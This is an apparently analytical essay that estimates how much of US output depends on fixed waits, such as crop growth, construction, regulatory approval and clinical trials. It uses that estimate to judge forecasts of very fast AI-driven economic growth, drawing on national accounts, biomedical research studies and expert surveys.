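The best-known list comes from Dourado's 2023 essay, *Heretical thoughts on AI*. Dourado picks housing, energy, transport and health because only big sectors can change total productivity much. In housing, the main obstacle is land-use policy, which depends on local politics. In energy, anyone building a pipeline, transmission line or power plant on federal land can expect years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, Dourado points to the ban on supersonic flight over the United States, which was then 50 years old. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what Dourado calls industry dysfunction.

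Nearly all of these obstacles are regulatory or political. Dourado blames the long waits for energy projects on the approval process, not the building work. The essay gives no GDP share for the four sectors. It gives one only for media, at perhaps 2 percent of global GDP. Media is also the only industry Dourado is sure AI will disrupt.

Housing, energy, transport and health care together make up over a third of US GDP, according to *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang. They cite regulation and complex physical processes as the obstacles to transformative AI in these sectors. They don't show how they calculated the figure.

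*Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024), a detailed table from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, allows a rough check of the "over a third" figure. In 2023, housing made up 9.5 percent of GDP, health care and social assistance 7.4 percent, construction 4.4 percent, transport and warehousing 3.4 percent, utilities 1.6 percent and mining 1.5 percent, for a total of about 28 percent. Adding other real estate, oil refining, public hospitals, and the manufacture of drugs and vehicles brings the total to about 34 percent, so "over a third" is possible but generous. The figure measures the slow share, since it counts whole sectors in which AI might meet any kind of obstacle.

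To show how such sectors could limit growth, Ramani and Wang also describe an economy that only writes articles and constructs buildings. Making writing 100 times faster might only double its output. The formula for total output also gives a doubling if each activity starts with half of all spending and σ is 0.5. Output would rise 1.3-fold if σ were 0.25 and 5.3-fold if it were 0.8.

Clancy comes closer to sorting by the kind of wait. In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy separates limits of time, such as growing seasons, viewing hours and tests that have to run their course, from regulation and from work where customers want a human, but doesn't estimate the size of any group. Besiroglu replied that the bottleneck argument requires a large number of tasks that AI cannot automate, "say on the order of 25% or more". Neither had a measurement to show whether the economy is above or below that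 threshold.

### An illustrative range

The table below uses the 2023 accounts to make a rough count, with industries sorted into four groups. It is an illustration, not a published estimate. The narrow total includes only industries where the wait is part of the production process or the service itself. The broad total adds industries that often need official approval before they can expand, and others where the case for a fixed wait is weaker.

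| Kind of wait | Narrow count, percent of GDP | Added in the broad count | Broad count, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals growing | 1.0 (farms 0.8; forestry and fishing 0.2) | Nothing | 1.0 |
| Building | 3.7 (construction except maintenance and repair) | Maintenance and repair 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Prior approval | 0 | Utilities 1.6; mining 1.5; drug manufacturing 0.9; air, rail and pipeline transport 1.0 | 5.0 |
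| Elapsed time as the product | 2.3 (hotels and other accommodation 0.9; nursing and residential care 0.7; social assistance, including child care, 0.7) | Private education 1.1; state and local public education 3.6; performing arts, spectator sports and museums 0.6 | 7.6 |
| **Total** | **7.0** | | **18.0** |

Some of these choices are debatable. Education is in the broad count but not the narrow one because AI tutors might teach the same material in less than a school year, although parents who rely on school for child care would still want the hours. Social assistance is in the narrow count because it includes child care, but it also includes services that depend little on elapsed time. The narrow count leaves out approvals because a government could shorten them by changing its rules.

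Including housing would make the biggest difference, raising the broad total from 18 to 27.5 percent. That is above Besiroglu's 25 percent line, though that line refers to tasks, not sectors. About three quarters of housing's share is imputed rent, an estimate of what owner-occupiers would pay to rent their homes. Most of the homes already exist, so nobody has to wait for the service they provide. More homes would take time to build, but in expensive cities, scarce land and land-use rules probably matter more than building time.

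Construction makes a similar difference to the narrow total. If robots could build as quickly as Binder thinks possible, it would be reasonable to leave construction out, which would reduce the total to 3.3 percent. Defensible counts therefore range from about 3 to about 28 percent, depending mainly on what one decides about two industries.

Errors in the data are small compared with the effect of the decision about housing. The Bureau of Economic Analysis warns that its most detailed estimates are much less reliable than its broader ones, which affects the figures for maintenance, drug manufacturing and public education. The shares also change little from year to year. DBnomics' *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product*, a copy of the official series, puts agriculture, forestry and fishing at 1.0 percent of GDP in 2023 and 0.9 percent in 2024. Construction was at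 4.5 percent by mid-2024. The bureau scheduled its next annual revision for September 30, 2026, according to its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), but a revision would have to be extraordinarily large to matter as much as the housing decision.

### Why a sector total overstates waiting

A sector's value added includes all the wages and profits earned in it, most of which have nothing to do with waiting. For example, agriculture, forestry and fishing had a value added of $272 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Purchased inputs and employees' pay come to about 73 percent of the value of the sector's output, according to DBnomics' *Shares of Gross Output by Industry*. If producers paid for all of this six months before they sold anything, and the interest rate was 5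 percent, the wait would cost them about $13 billion a year, or 0.04 percent of GDP.

The wait would cost more in a faster-growing economy, where money could earn more elsewhere. If it could earn 30 percent a year, the same six months would cost more than a quarter of the farm sector's current value added. Today, though, most of what farms produce pays for land, machinery and labor.

Many waits can happen at the same time, as when crops grow in separate fields. A city with twice as many hotels can sell twice as many nights, and the same is true of nursing homes and nurseries if there are enough people or robots to staff them. In these industries the wait is part of the service, so nobody would want to shorten it, and it doesn't stop them from expanding.

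The expansion may eventually stop because customers have no more time to spare. A child can't use more than 24 hours of care a day, however rich the parents are, and Clancy makes a similar point about films and video games. Once everyone has as many hours of care or entertainment as they want, further growth has to come from better quality or a larger population. This limits demand for these services, but it need not hold back the rest of the economy if people spend their extra income on other things.

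### Why it can also understate waiting

Value added leaves out everything a slow industry buys from others, even when those purchases would be useless without that industry. Construction's value added was 4.4 percent of GDP in 2023. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product* (2026), spending on structures that year was $2.48 trillion, or 8.9 percent of GDP. The larger figure includes the steel, cement, lifts and design work that go into a building. A mill can roll the steel in an afternoon, but the steel earns nothing for the building's owner until the building opens.

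Farming's share of GDP similarly leaves out the industries it supplies. Food, drink and tobacco manufacturers, grocery wholesalers, food shops and restaurants together made up 4.9 percent of GDP in 2023, nearly five times as much as farms, forestry and fishing. None of them could expand for long without more crops and livestock.

Companies in many industries run tests that take months, but national accounts don't separate this waiting from the rest of their output. The table counts chipmaking as fast, even though a chip factory takes around two years to build. The accounts also leave out unpaid work at home, so the years parents spend bringing up children hardly appear in them.

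### Hulten's theorem

Economists have good reason to start from an industry's size. Charles Hulten published a theorem in 1978 showing that, in an efficient and competitive economy, a small increase in one industry's productivity raises total output by that increase times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. The theorem uses sales rather than value added because a more productive industry also gets more out of the inputs it buys.

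Value added in agriculture, forestry and fishing was 39.3 percent of the sector's gross output in 2025 and about 0.9 percent of GDP, so the sector's sales were about 2.3 percent of GDP. Under the theorem, a 10 percent rise in the sector's productivity would therefore increase total output by roughly 0.23 percent. This calculation doesn't require knowing who buys the crops or what they make from them, because under the theorem's assumptions prices already reflect how much buyers value a little more food.

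People in rich countries spend a small share of their income on farm products because food is plentiful, not because they could do without it. That share can change quickly when supply is tight. US agricultural value added rose 79 percent, from $164 billion in 2020 to $294 billion in 2022. Most of the increase came from higher prices, which made the sector look much larger even though crops took as long to grow as before.

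Today's shares are therefore a poor guide to changes as large as those in AI growth forecasts. Suppose an industry accounts for 2 percent of spending, and its output stays the same while everything else grows tenfold. The formula for total output gives these results.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Total output, compared with today | The industry's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shares stay as they are) | 9.5 times | 2% |
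| 0.5 | 8.5 times | 17% |
| 0.25 | 3.6 times | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 times | Almost 100% |

Ignoring the industry would be reasonable if shares stayed as they are. At a σ of 0.1, the industry would stop most of the growth. We cannot distinguish these cases by counting slow sectors, because the industry has 2 percent of spending in all of them.

In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu sets three conditions for a resource to be a serious bottleneck. The economy must need it, it must be very hard to replace even with much better technology, and even a great effort must be unable to increase its supply roughly tenfold. These conditions also apply to slow industries. Hotels probably fail the first. Grain meets the first and perhaps the second, but farmers could plant more, at least until they ran short of land or water. Advanced chips meet the first two, but their supply can still grow after a long wait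 for new factories. Very few of the industries in the table clearly meet all three conditions, though a small supplier within one of them might.

Present shares can mislead in the other direction too. A reply to Dourado in the forum discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* argues that the semiconductor industry alone could become the main driver of faster growth, around 2040 if it grew 30 percent a year and around 2030 if it doubled every year. Chips and other electronic components made up 0.4 percent of US GDP in 2023. If they grew 30 percent a year and the rest of the economy grew 2 percent, they would make up about a fifth of GDP by 2040 and add about 6 percentage points to annual growth.

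This works only if chips don't get cheaper relative to everything else. Clancy expects relative prices to fall in industries that AI speeds up, and the record so far is closer to that view. The chip industry's share of US GDP was 0.4 percent in every year from 2016 to 2023, although chips improved a great deal.

### Output that waits for approval

Regulatory waits are the hardest to find in the accounts, which record what firms build and sell, not what they have applied to build. A power line stuck in review adds nothing to GDP except the fees of the lawyers and consultants working on it. An illegal activity has a share of zero, as supersonic passenger flights over land did when Dourado wrote. The 5 percent in the approval row of the table is therefore the size of some industries that need permission, and it could be far from the output that approval delays hold back. Dourado, Ramani and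 Wang, and Clancy all treat regulation as a major obstacle, but none estimates how much output or investment is waiting for a permit.

Based on spending on structures in 2023, if every project had waited a year for permits, projects worth about $2.5 trillion, or 9 percent of GDP, would have been waiting at any moment. With a three-year wait, the share would have been 27 percent. These amounts are not lost output, because builders can apply ahead for projects they expect to need.

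The loss comes from projects that firms can't foresee. Suppose that firms apply for permits only when demand appears and that approval takes three years. The amount of building under way would then be 6 percent lower than firms would like in an economy growing by 2 percent a year, and 54 percent lower in one growing by 30 percent. An approval system that is only a nuisance today could therefore seriously constrain building during an AI boom.

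### Whether regulatory delay is a choice

The count should include these delays, even though people made the rules that cause them and can change them. Dourado says the remedy is political work on land use, energy projects, transport and trials, and he expects stagnation to continue without it, however good AI gets. Some of the rules have little to do with time. Ramani and Wang quote the journalist Callum Williams, who notes that train drivers on the London Underground earn close to twice the national median, although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades.

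Rules that do the public a lot of harm can last a long time because some people gain from them. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, cites research by Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, who found that market leaders are much more likely than other firms to have political connections and much less likely to innovate. AI could also lengthen some delays. Williams points out that an opponent of a new building can use a chatbot to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which someone then has to answer. Planning officers could use AI to reply, but a hearing or a lawsuit would still take time.

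Besiroglu suggests that the resistance might break down if AI makes human labour much less valuable, because workers would lose political influence and the people who profit from AI may shape the rules instead. Clancy objects that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since AI would gain that much economic power only if the bottlenecks had already failed to stop it. The objection seems right for rules that cover most of the economy, but it is weaker for rules that affect a few industries, because AI could make its owners rich elsewhere first.

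The size of reform's effect on growth is also uncertain. EIG cites a study by Goldschlag and Tabarrok, who found that federal regulation alone cannot explain why American business has become less dynamic. They did not study waiting times, and local housing rules might matter more than federal ones. Still, their result is a reason to be careful about assuming that growth would rise sharply as soon as permits were granted.

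The other argument for keeping some delays is that they prevent harm. Part of the time an approval takes is spent in a queue, which more officials or better software could shorten. Another part may be spent collecting evidence, such as when an aircraft maker bends a wing thousands of times to see when it cracks. As with a drug trial, abolishing the approval would not produce the answer any sooner, and passengers would fly before it was known. GDP is a poor measure of this trade-off because it includes the cost of the test but not the benefit of avoiding a crash.

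Fast growth raises both the value of this kind of evidence and the cost of waiting for it. Suppose that a new type of power plant has a flaw that shows up only after five years. If the number of these plants grows by 2 percent a year, about 9 percent of them will be less than five years old when the first failures occur. If it grows by 30 percent a year, the share will be 73 percent. So even a government that cared only about output might want to keep some of the waiting time.

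## Expert estimates and observed timelines in medical research

People who run medical research projects usually know how long the work takes, which national accounts do not record. In medicine we can therefore compare claims about waiting with actual durations. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, a 2025 paper by Hebenstreit and colleagues in Vienna, estimates how much general-purpose AI could speed up a biomedical project and treats some of the project's time as impossible to shorten.

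### Speed-ups for nine research tasks

Hebenstreit and colleagues divide a research project into nine tasks: reviewing the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiments, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing a manuscript and getting it published. They class only running the experiments as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive, although much of the time for ethics approval and publication is spent waiting for committees, editors and reviewers.

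To find out how much faster AI might do these tasks, they searched for published speed-ups and found 20 in 16 publications. These speed-ups fall into two clusters. In the lower one, consultants worked 1.3 times as fast with AI, professional writers 1.7 times and programmers 2.2 times. In the higher one, an AI system called PaperQA2 took eight minutes to write a Wikipedia-style science article, a job that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours.

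Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore assume that current AI could speed up work throughout a project by a factor of 2. For future AI, they assume factors of 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical ones, which they call conservative because several published results are higher. Their search ended in March 2025, so the factor of 2 describes systems that are now well out of date.

Many of the physical speed-ups are gains in throughput. One automated chemistry laboratory ran 688 experiments in eight days. At half a day per experiment, a person would have needed 344 days, so the laboratory was about 40 times as fast. But it handled 16 samples at a time, so it ran 43 batches. If the batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours, roughly as long as a person takes to do one experiment. Almost all of the gain came from running samples side by side and working through the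 night.

Some waits did get shorter. Another automated laboratory cut the time for sintering, which uses heat to fuse a powder into a solid, from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes.

Other figures are forecasts or company claims. Three of the 12 physical speed-ups come from one protein-engineering project, which took six months, while the usual methods take 6 to 12. Its developers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Hebenstreit and colleagues count each forecast as a separate speed-up. Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for customers, claims to produce data 90 times faster than usual, but by its own figures customers publish only about twice as fast.

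### A fixed wait in a fast project

Hebenstreit and colleagues combine the factors in a simple formula:

project time = (time that can shrink ÷ speed-up) + time that cannot shrink

This formula measures bottlenecks in months, whereas Benjamin Jones's model of research measures them in money. The paper's example is a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments. Three of those 12 months are biological processes, such as cell growth, that nobody can speed up. If everything else goes twice as fast, the project takes 19.5 months, which is 1.8 times as fast overall. With the factors for future AI, it takes 3.6 months, which is ten times as fast, and three of those months are the fixed wait. Without the wait, the project would take about three weeks and go 50 times as fast.

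The three months are an assumption. The table illustrates how much the speed-up depends on it for a project that is half cognitive and half physical work. If all the work can be shortened, the future factors reduce cognitive work to 0.5 percent of the project's original time and physical work to 2 percent, a 40-fold speed-up. If a tenth of the original time, all of it physical, cannot be shortened, 12.1 percent of the time remains and the speed-up is about eightfold.

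| Share of original time that cannot shrink | Everything else twice as fast | Factors of 100 and 25 | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 40 times | No limit |
| 1% | 2.0 times | 29 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 1.9 times | 14 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 8.3 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 1.6 times | 3.8 times | 4 times |

If a tenth of a project's time is fixed, doubling the speed of the rest makes the whole project about 1.8 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Researchers would barely notice the difference, so experience with modest speed-ups is weak evidence about how much of a project's time is fixed.

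The formula also assumes a fixed number of experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave out simulations that could replace experiments, and AI that could reduce the number a project needs by choosing them better. Suppose the three fixed months in their example were three one-month rounds of cell culture. If better choices made two rounds unnecessary, the project would take 1.6 months instead of 3.6.

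### What eight researchers expect

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight researchers who had led or coordinated projects published in journals such as *Immunity* and *Nature*. Each described one project. The projects took 72 months on average, including about 20 months running experiments, 14 getting the paper published and 12 analysing data. The researchers then imagined doing the same project with very advanced AI available to everyone involved, including the ethics committee and the journal editors.

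Most of the experts did not believe that the core of research could be sped up so much. All seven who answered the question thought a factor of 100 was too high for designing experiments. Seven of the eight rejected it for forming hypotheses, and seven rejected the factor of 25 for running experiments. More of them accepted large speed-ups for paperwork. Four of seven found a factor of 100 plausible for ethics approval, as did four of eight for writing the manuscript.

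In the survey, researchers also rated how much each of 12 possible limits would hold research back. The table shows how many researchers chose each rating for four of these limits.

| Possible limit | Crucial | Major | Moderate | Minor | Insignificant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, physical and chemical time | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality and availability of data | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
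| Need for people to be accountable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| How fast scientists can absorb new findings | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

As a group, the researchers gave irreducible time the same rating as data problems. The only limit that all eight rated at least moderate was how fast the scientific community can absorb new findings. This limit belongs to the slow share, but it is unclear whether it also belongs to the gated share, because AI might help scientists read and check results.

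Estimates of irreducible time probably vary partly because projects differ. A researcher who has to observe patients three months after a treatment faces a fixed wait that someone working mainly with existing data does not. So the survey is decent evidence that fixed waits matter a lot in some projects and very little in others.

Eight people are too few to show how common either kind of project is. Four of them rated irreducible time as a major or crucial limit, which, even in a random sample, would be compatible with a true share of about 16 to 84 percent of researchers. The sample was not random. All eight had published in leading journals, half of them in *Immunity* or *Allergy*. They had also seen the published speed-ups before answering, which may have influenced their judgement. One expected "to be wrong about most of" their own estimates.

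The ratings also cannot be converted into months, because a researcher could reasonably call either a three-month or a 12-month wait crucial. With the factors for future AI and no fixed wait, the average project in the survey would go about 55 times as fast. One three-month wait would reduce this to 17 times, and one 12-month wait would reduce it to between five and six times. The survey would have been much more useful for estimating the gated share if it had asked how long the waits were.

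### From recruitment to approval

Most new treatments also have to go through human trials. A new drug typically spends seven years in them, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Those years include several kinds of delay.

Trials first need permission and volunteers. When researchers sent one protocol for a brain-injury study to 66 European ethics boards, average approval times ranged from 50 to 138 days, according to a study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite. Blekhman writes that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and longer if they must have rare characteristics. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules*, reports that Anthropic blames enrolment, not science, for delays in up to 80 percent of trials. That figure doesn't measure how much of a trial's time recruitment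 takes.

Volunteers for trials are scarce, which limits how far extra hospitals and better matching of patients to trials could speed up recruitment. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that personalised treatments would divide patients into ever smaller groups, making each trial harder to fill. Recruitment could also slow if AI invented many promising drugs at once, because their trials would compete for the same volunteers. If 1,000 people with a disease volunteered each year and each drug needed a trial of 500, filling the trials for 20 drugs would take ten years.

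The time for dosing and follow-up depends on the disease. In osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, the large final trials (Phase III) typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, according to the geneticist Teslo's 2026 essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, published by Asimov Press. The trials take so long because fractures are rare and hard to predict, and researchers have to wait for enough of them to happen.

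Part of this wait is for enough events to occur, which would happen sooner in a larger trial. Following 30,000 people for one year gives as many person-years of observation as following 10,000 people for three years. The larger trial would cost more, and it would miss any benefit or harm that appears only in the second or third year. Teslo estimates that the existing trials cost $500 million to $1 billion each.

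Data analysis and regulatory review depend least on biology. The surveyed researchers spent 12 months analysing data, which gives a rough idea of how long analysis can take, though most of their work was laboratory research. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it, and on a priority application within six. Extra staff and better software could shorten both steps.

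Slow trials hold up new treatments, not the ordinary care that makes up most of health care's share of GDP.

Amodei recently predicted that AI will make Alzheimer's disease, heart attacks and mental illness "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review considers seven years of testing enough to rule this out, but a drug that entered trials within two years could still finish in time. The high failure rate is a bigger problem. According to Teslo, only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and a decade leaves no room for a second seven-year attempt. Testing ten independent candidates at once would give a 65 percent chance that at least one works, if there were enough patients for ten trials.

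### Strong drugs and slow trials

Amodei thinks that trials of future drugs will be much shorter. In his 2024 essay he accepts that bureaucracy delays trials, but blames much of the slowness on having to evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so a trial needs a huge number of patients to establish whether the drug does more good than harm.

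For drugs that work really well, he expects a delay of about a year from start to finish. He thinks a few attempts, with many drugs in trials at once, would still allow 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times.

Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. With a better molecule, researchers still have to recruit patients, ship vials to hospitals and find out what the regulator wants. The main example is osteoporosis, which has an unusually reliable animal model. Its Phase III trials succeed 83.7 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent across all diseases. Yet these trials are among the largest and longest, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

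The essay criticises Amodei for predicting one-year trials in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, Patel supposes that trials take a year, and Amodei says only that they will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". The criticism still applies to Amodei's view, because the one-year figure appears in his own 2024 essay.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the chance that a drug works from how well it works. A high success rate does not shorten a trial, as osteoporosis shows, but a large effect can. A standard statistical formula gives the number of events, such as fractures, that a trial has to observe:

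events needed ≈ 42 ÷ (ln h)²

Here h is the risk for patients on the drug divided by the risk for the others, and ln is the natural logarithm. A trial designed with this formula has a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. The table illustrates a trial with 12,000 volunteers, half of them on the drug, and assumes that 2 percent of people not taking the drug have a fracture each year.

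| Reduction in fractures | Fractures needed | Time to observe them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 88 | 6 months |
| 90% | 8 | 3 weeks |

This supports Amodei on one kind of wait. A trial of a drug that prevents half of all fractures could show a benefit in an eighth of the time needed for a weak drug. But the table assumes the drug works from the first day and all volunteers enrol at once. It also leaves out safety. If a drug causes harm only after two years of use, a three-week trial will not detect the harm, however effective the drug is.

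Successful drugs can also make later trials slower. Tomašev and colleagues note that a new drug has to be tested against a growing set of existing treatments. If doctors already had a drug that halved fractures, only 1 percent of the comparison group would have a fracture each year. A trial of a new drug that halved the remaining risk would need about a year to detect the effect, instead of six months.

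Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as bone density that changes earlier and reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Teslo reports that the FDA accepts short-term surrogates in about 92 percent of its approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of its approvals for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment, and the study behind these figures attributes the difference to the time it takes to bring a drug to market.

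Scientists need evidence that a surrogate predicts the real outcome, and collecting that evidence can take as long as the trials the surrogate would replace. For bone density, many of the necessary trials had already been run, but different companies held the data. Getting the measure qualified for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, which Teslo blames on the scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. Validating a surrogate for ageing treatments would be harder, because the outcomes it has to predict may take decades to appear.

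The two sides agree more about regulation. In the interview with Patel, Amodei worries that AI will discover drugs faster than the approval system can process them, and he wants a simpler process for drugs whose benefits are clear. Teslo recommends Australia's approach to early trials, in which an ethics committee approves the trial and the national regulator only receives a notification. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that sites there can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

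### The COVID-19 vaccines

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are the best-known case of fast testing. Amodei says that regulators approved them in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Nine months is roughly a ninth of the seven years that a drug typically spends in human testing, although that average covers very different products. The table shows how the time was spent.

| Step | What happened in 2020 | Effect on time |
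|---|---|---|
| Trial phases | Pfizer and BioNTech ran successive phases as one continuous trial | Overlapped |
| Manufacturing | Companies made doses before they had trial results | Overlapped |
| Recruitment | Pfizer's main trial enrolled over 40,000 people in under four months | Shortened |
| Regulatory review | The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the application | Shortened |
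| Gap between doses | Three weeks for Pfizer's vaccine and four for Moderna's | Not shortened |
| Follow-up | The FDA required a median of two months after the last dose, and companies collected later data during the rollout | Partly postponed |

The gap between doses and the two months of follow-up take a typical volunteer nearly three months. If we treat that as the minimum for this kind of trial, the observed nine months were about three times as long as necessary. The extra time was spent partly on smaller early trials and partly on enrolling tens of thousands of people.

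The two months that Amodei suggests would be shorter than this minimum. To approve a vaccine that quickly, regulators would have had to accept less follow-up or a different kind of test, such as deliberately infecting volunteers. So the minimum time depends partly on how much evidence people want.

High infection rates shortened the trials considerably. A vaccine trial cannot finish until enough unvaccinated volunteers fall ill, and the companies could not make that happen faster. Suppose 20,000 volunteers receive a placebo and the trial needs 150 cases among them. If 1 percent of them fall ill each month, this takes about three weeks. If 1 percent fall ill each year, it takes nine months, and if only one in a thousand falls ill each year, it takes seven and a half years. A vaccine against a rare disease could therefore take years to test even if governments treated it as an emergency.

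Governments also ordered doses, and in some cases paid for production, before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. This removed the wait between a successful trial and the first deliveries, but it is an expensive way to save time for ordinary drugs. If 10 percent of drugs succeed, a company that builds a factory at the start of each drug's trials will build ten for every one it uses.

The nine months also exclude the decades of mRNA research before the pandemic and the time spent distributing the vaccine afterward. In the interview with Patel, Amodei says it took a year and a half to get the vaccine to everyone. Both periods affected when people could benefit, though neither consisted mainly of waiting that could not be shortened.

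The vaccines are therefore good evidence that institutions can remove most of the usual delay when they have the money and a reason to hurry. But we cannot assume the same fraction applies to the rest of medicine. If an osteoporosis trial followed patients for only three months, very few would have fractures, and researchers would learn almost nothing about whether the drug worked unless it was extraordinarily effective.

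### Observed time and minimum time

The vaccine case illustrates a general problem with using records of how people spend their time. In a 2016 study, Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American doctors and found that the doctors spent 27 percent of the working day face to face with patients and 49 percent on records and desk work. The study didn't measure the least time the doctors could have spent with patients, so it doesn't show that 27 percent of the job has to stay as it is. Some of the conversations may have been longer than necessary, and others too short.

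The same applies to waiting time. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another in which reviewers spent only about six hours on each review, so nearly all of the 17 weeks must have been queues and other work. The 66 ethics boards are a particularly clear case. They all considered the same protocol, so biology cannot explain why some approvals took almost three times as long as others.

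Mistakes and missed opportunities also lengthen observed timelines. One of the eight surveyed researchers described a project in which 12 months of experiments optimised the wrong thing. Amodei points out that scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay was in having the idea, since no experiment had to run for 25 years.

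Reorganising a laboratory can also show how much of its waiting was avoidable. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this without making the animals grow faster, by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

Frontier analysis, an economic method dating from the 1970s, could estimate irreducible time better than averages do. It compares organisations that do similar work and finds the least input any of them has used to produce a given output. For medical research, the input could be calendar time. Researchers would group trials by disease and by the strength of the evidence they produced, then find the fastest in each group. Even the fastest trial may have wasted time, so its duration would be an upper limit on the irreducible time,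 but a much closer one than the average.

Time records can also understate fixed waits. The survey asked researchers to divide each project's total duration according to the team's main focus, so waits in the background may not have counted. Suppose a colony of mice has to age for 12 months while the team spends those months analysing earlier data. The project's record might show a year of analysis and no waiting. If AI did the analysis in a day, the formula would predict a saving of nearly the whole year, but the team would still have to wait a year for the mice.

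## What growth forecasts imply about the slow share

Someone who thinks that much of the economy has to wait should expect slower growth, so a forecast of very fast growth limits how large the slow share can be. A low forecast doesn't show that the share is large, because forecasts can be low for many reasons.

### The Chicago Fed survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, March 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents forecast US growth both overall and under slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives median forecasts of annual growth, with company staff and policy researchers grouped as AI experts.

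| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The paper summarises the experts' forecast under rapid progress as growth of around 4 percent. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance on average, which helps explain their low overall forecast but not why they expect growth of only 3.5 percent if it happens. Some forecasts were much higher than the medians, with at least a quarter of the AI experts expecting growth of 10 percent or more in 2045–49 under rapid progress.

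Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also cited trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration, and limited supplies of energy, chips and data centres. One economist wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first" and that regulation would slow progress. Another expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because most firms can rent computing power without building anything themselves.

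Only some of these reasons involve waiting. A power station takes time to build, and a regulator may require a fixed period of testing. But a firm that takes 20 years to reorganise around a new technology is mostly slow for other reasons, and an ageing population would reduce growth even if every process were instant. The paper does not estimate how much each reason reduces growth.

The rapid scenario also assumes that some waiting disappears, because it includes AI researchers that can finish years of research in months or even days. Respondents who took this literally could not have based a low forecast on slow experiments. They could still have expected delays in using the results, and the instructions included a reminder that regulation, social norms and integration problems might hold back adoption.

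### Forecasts from AI companies

Well-known people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Amodei, who says AI could raise growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. They also quote Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which raises the possibility of 30 percent or more. The Anthropic researcher Douglas advises people to prepare for the economy to double, perhaps repeatedly, in the 2030s. These statements come without probabilities, and it is mostly unclear how long the growth would last.

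Clark, also of Anthropic, argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The same article reports that about 80 percent of each group asked by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the Chicago Fed survey, expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030.

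Moll and Imas say that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders but rare in published research. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 papers and models. Twelve put AI's contribution at between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. Of the other two, a paper by Korinek and Suh projects growth of about 18 percent a year if AI automates everything within 20 years, and GATE projects 30 percent. The list gives these two figures as additions to normal growth, but the summaries below it describe them as total growth rates.

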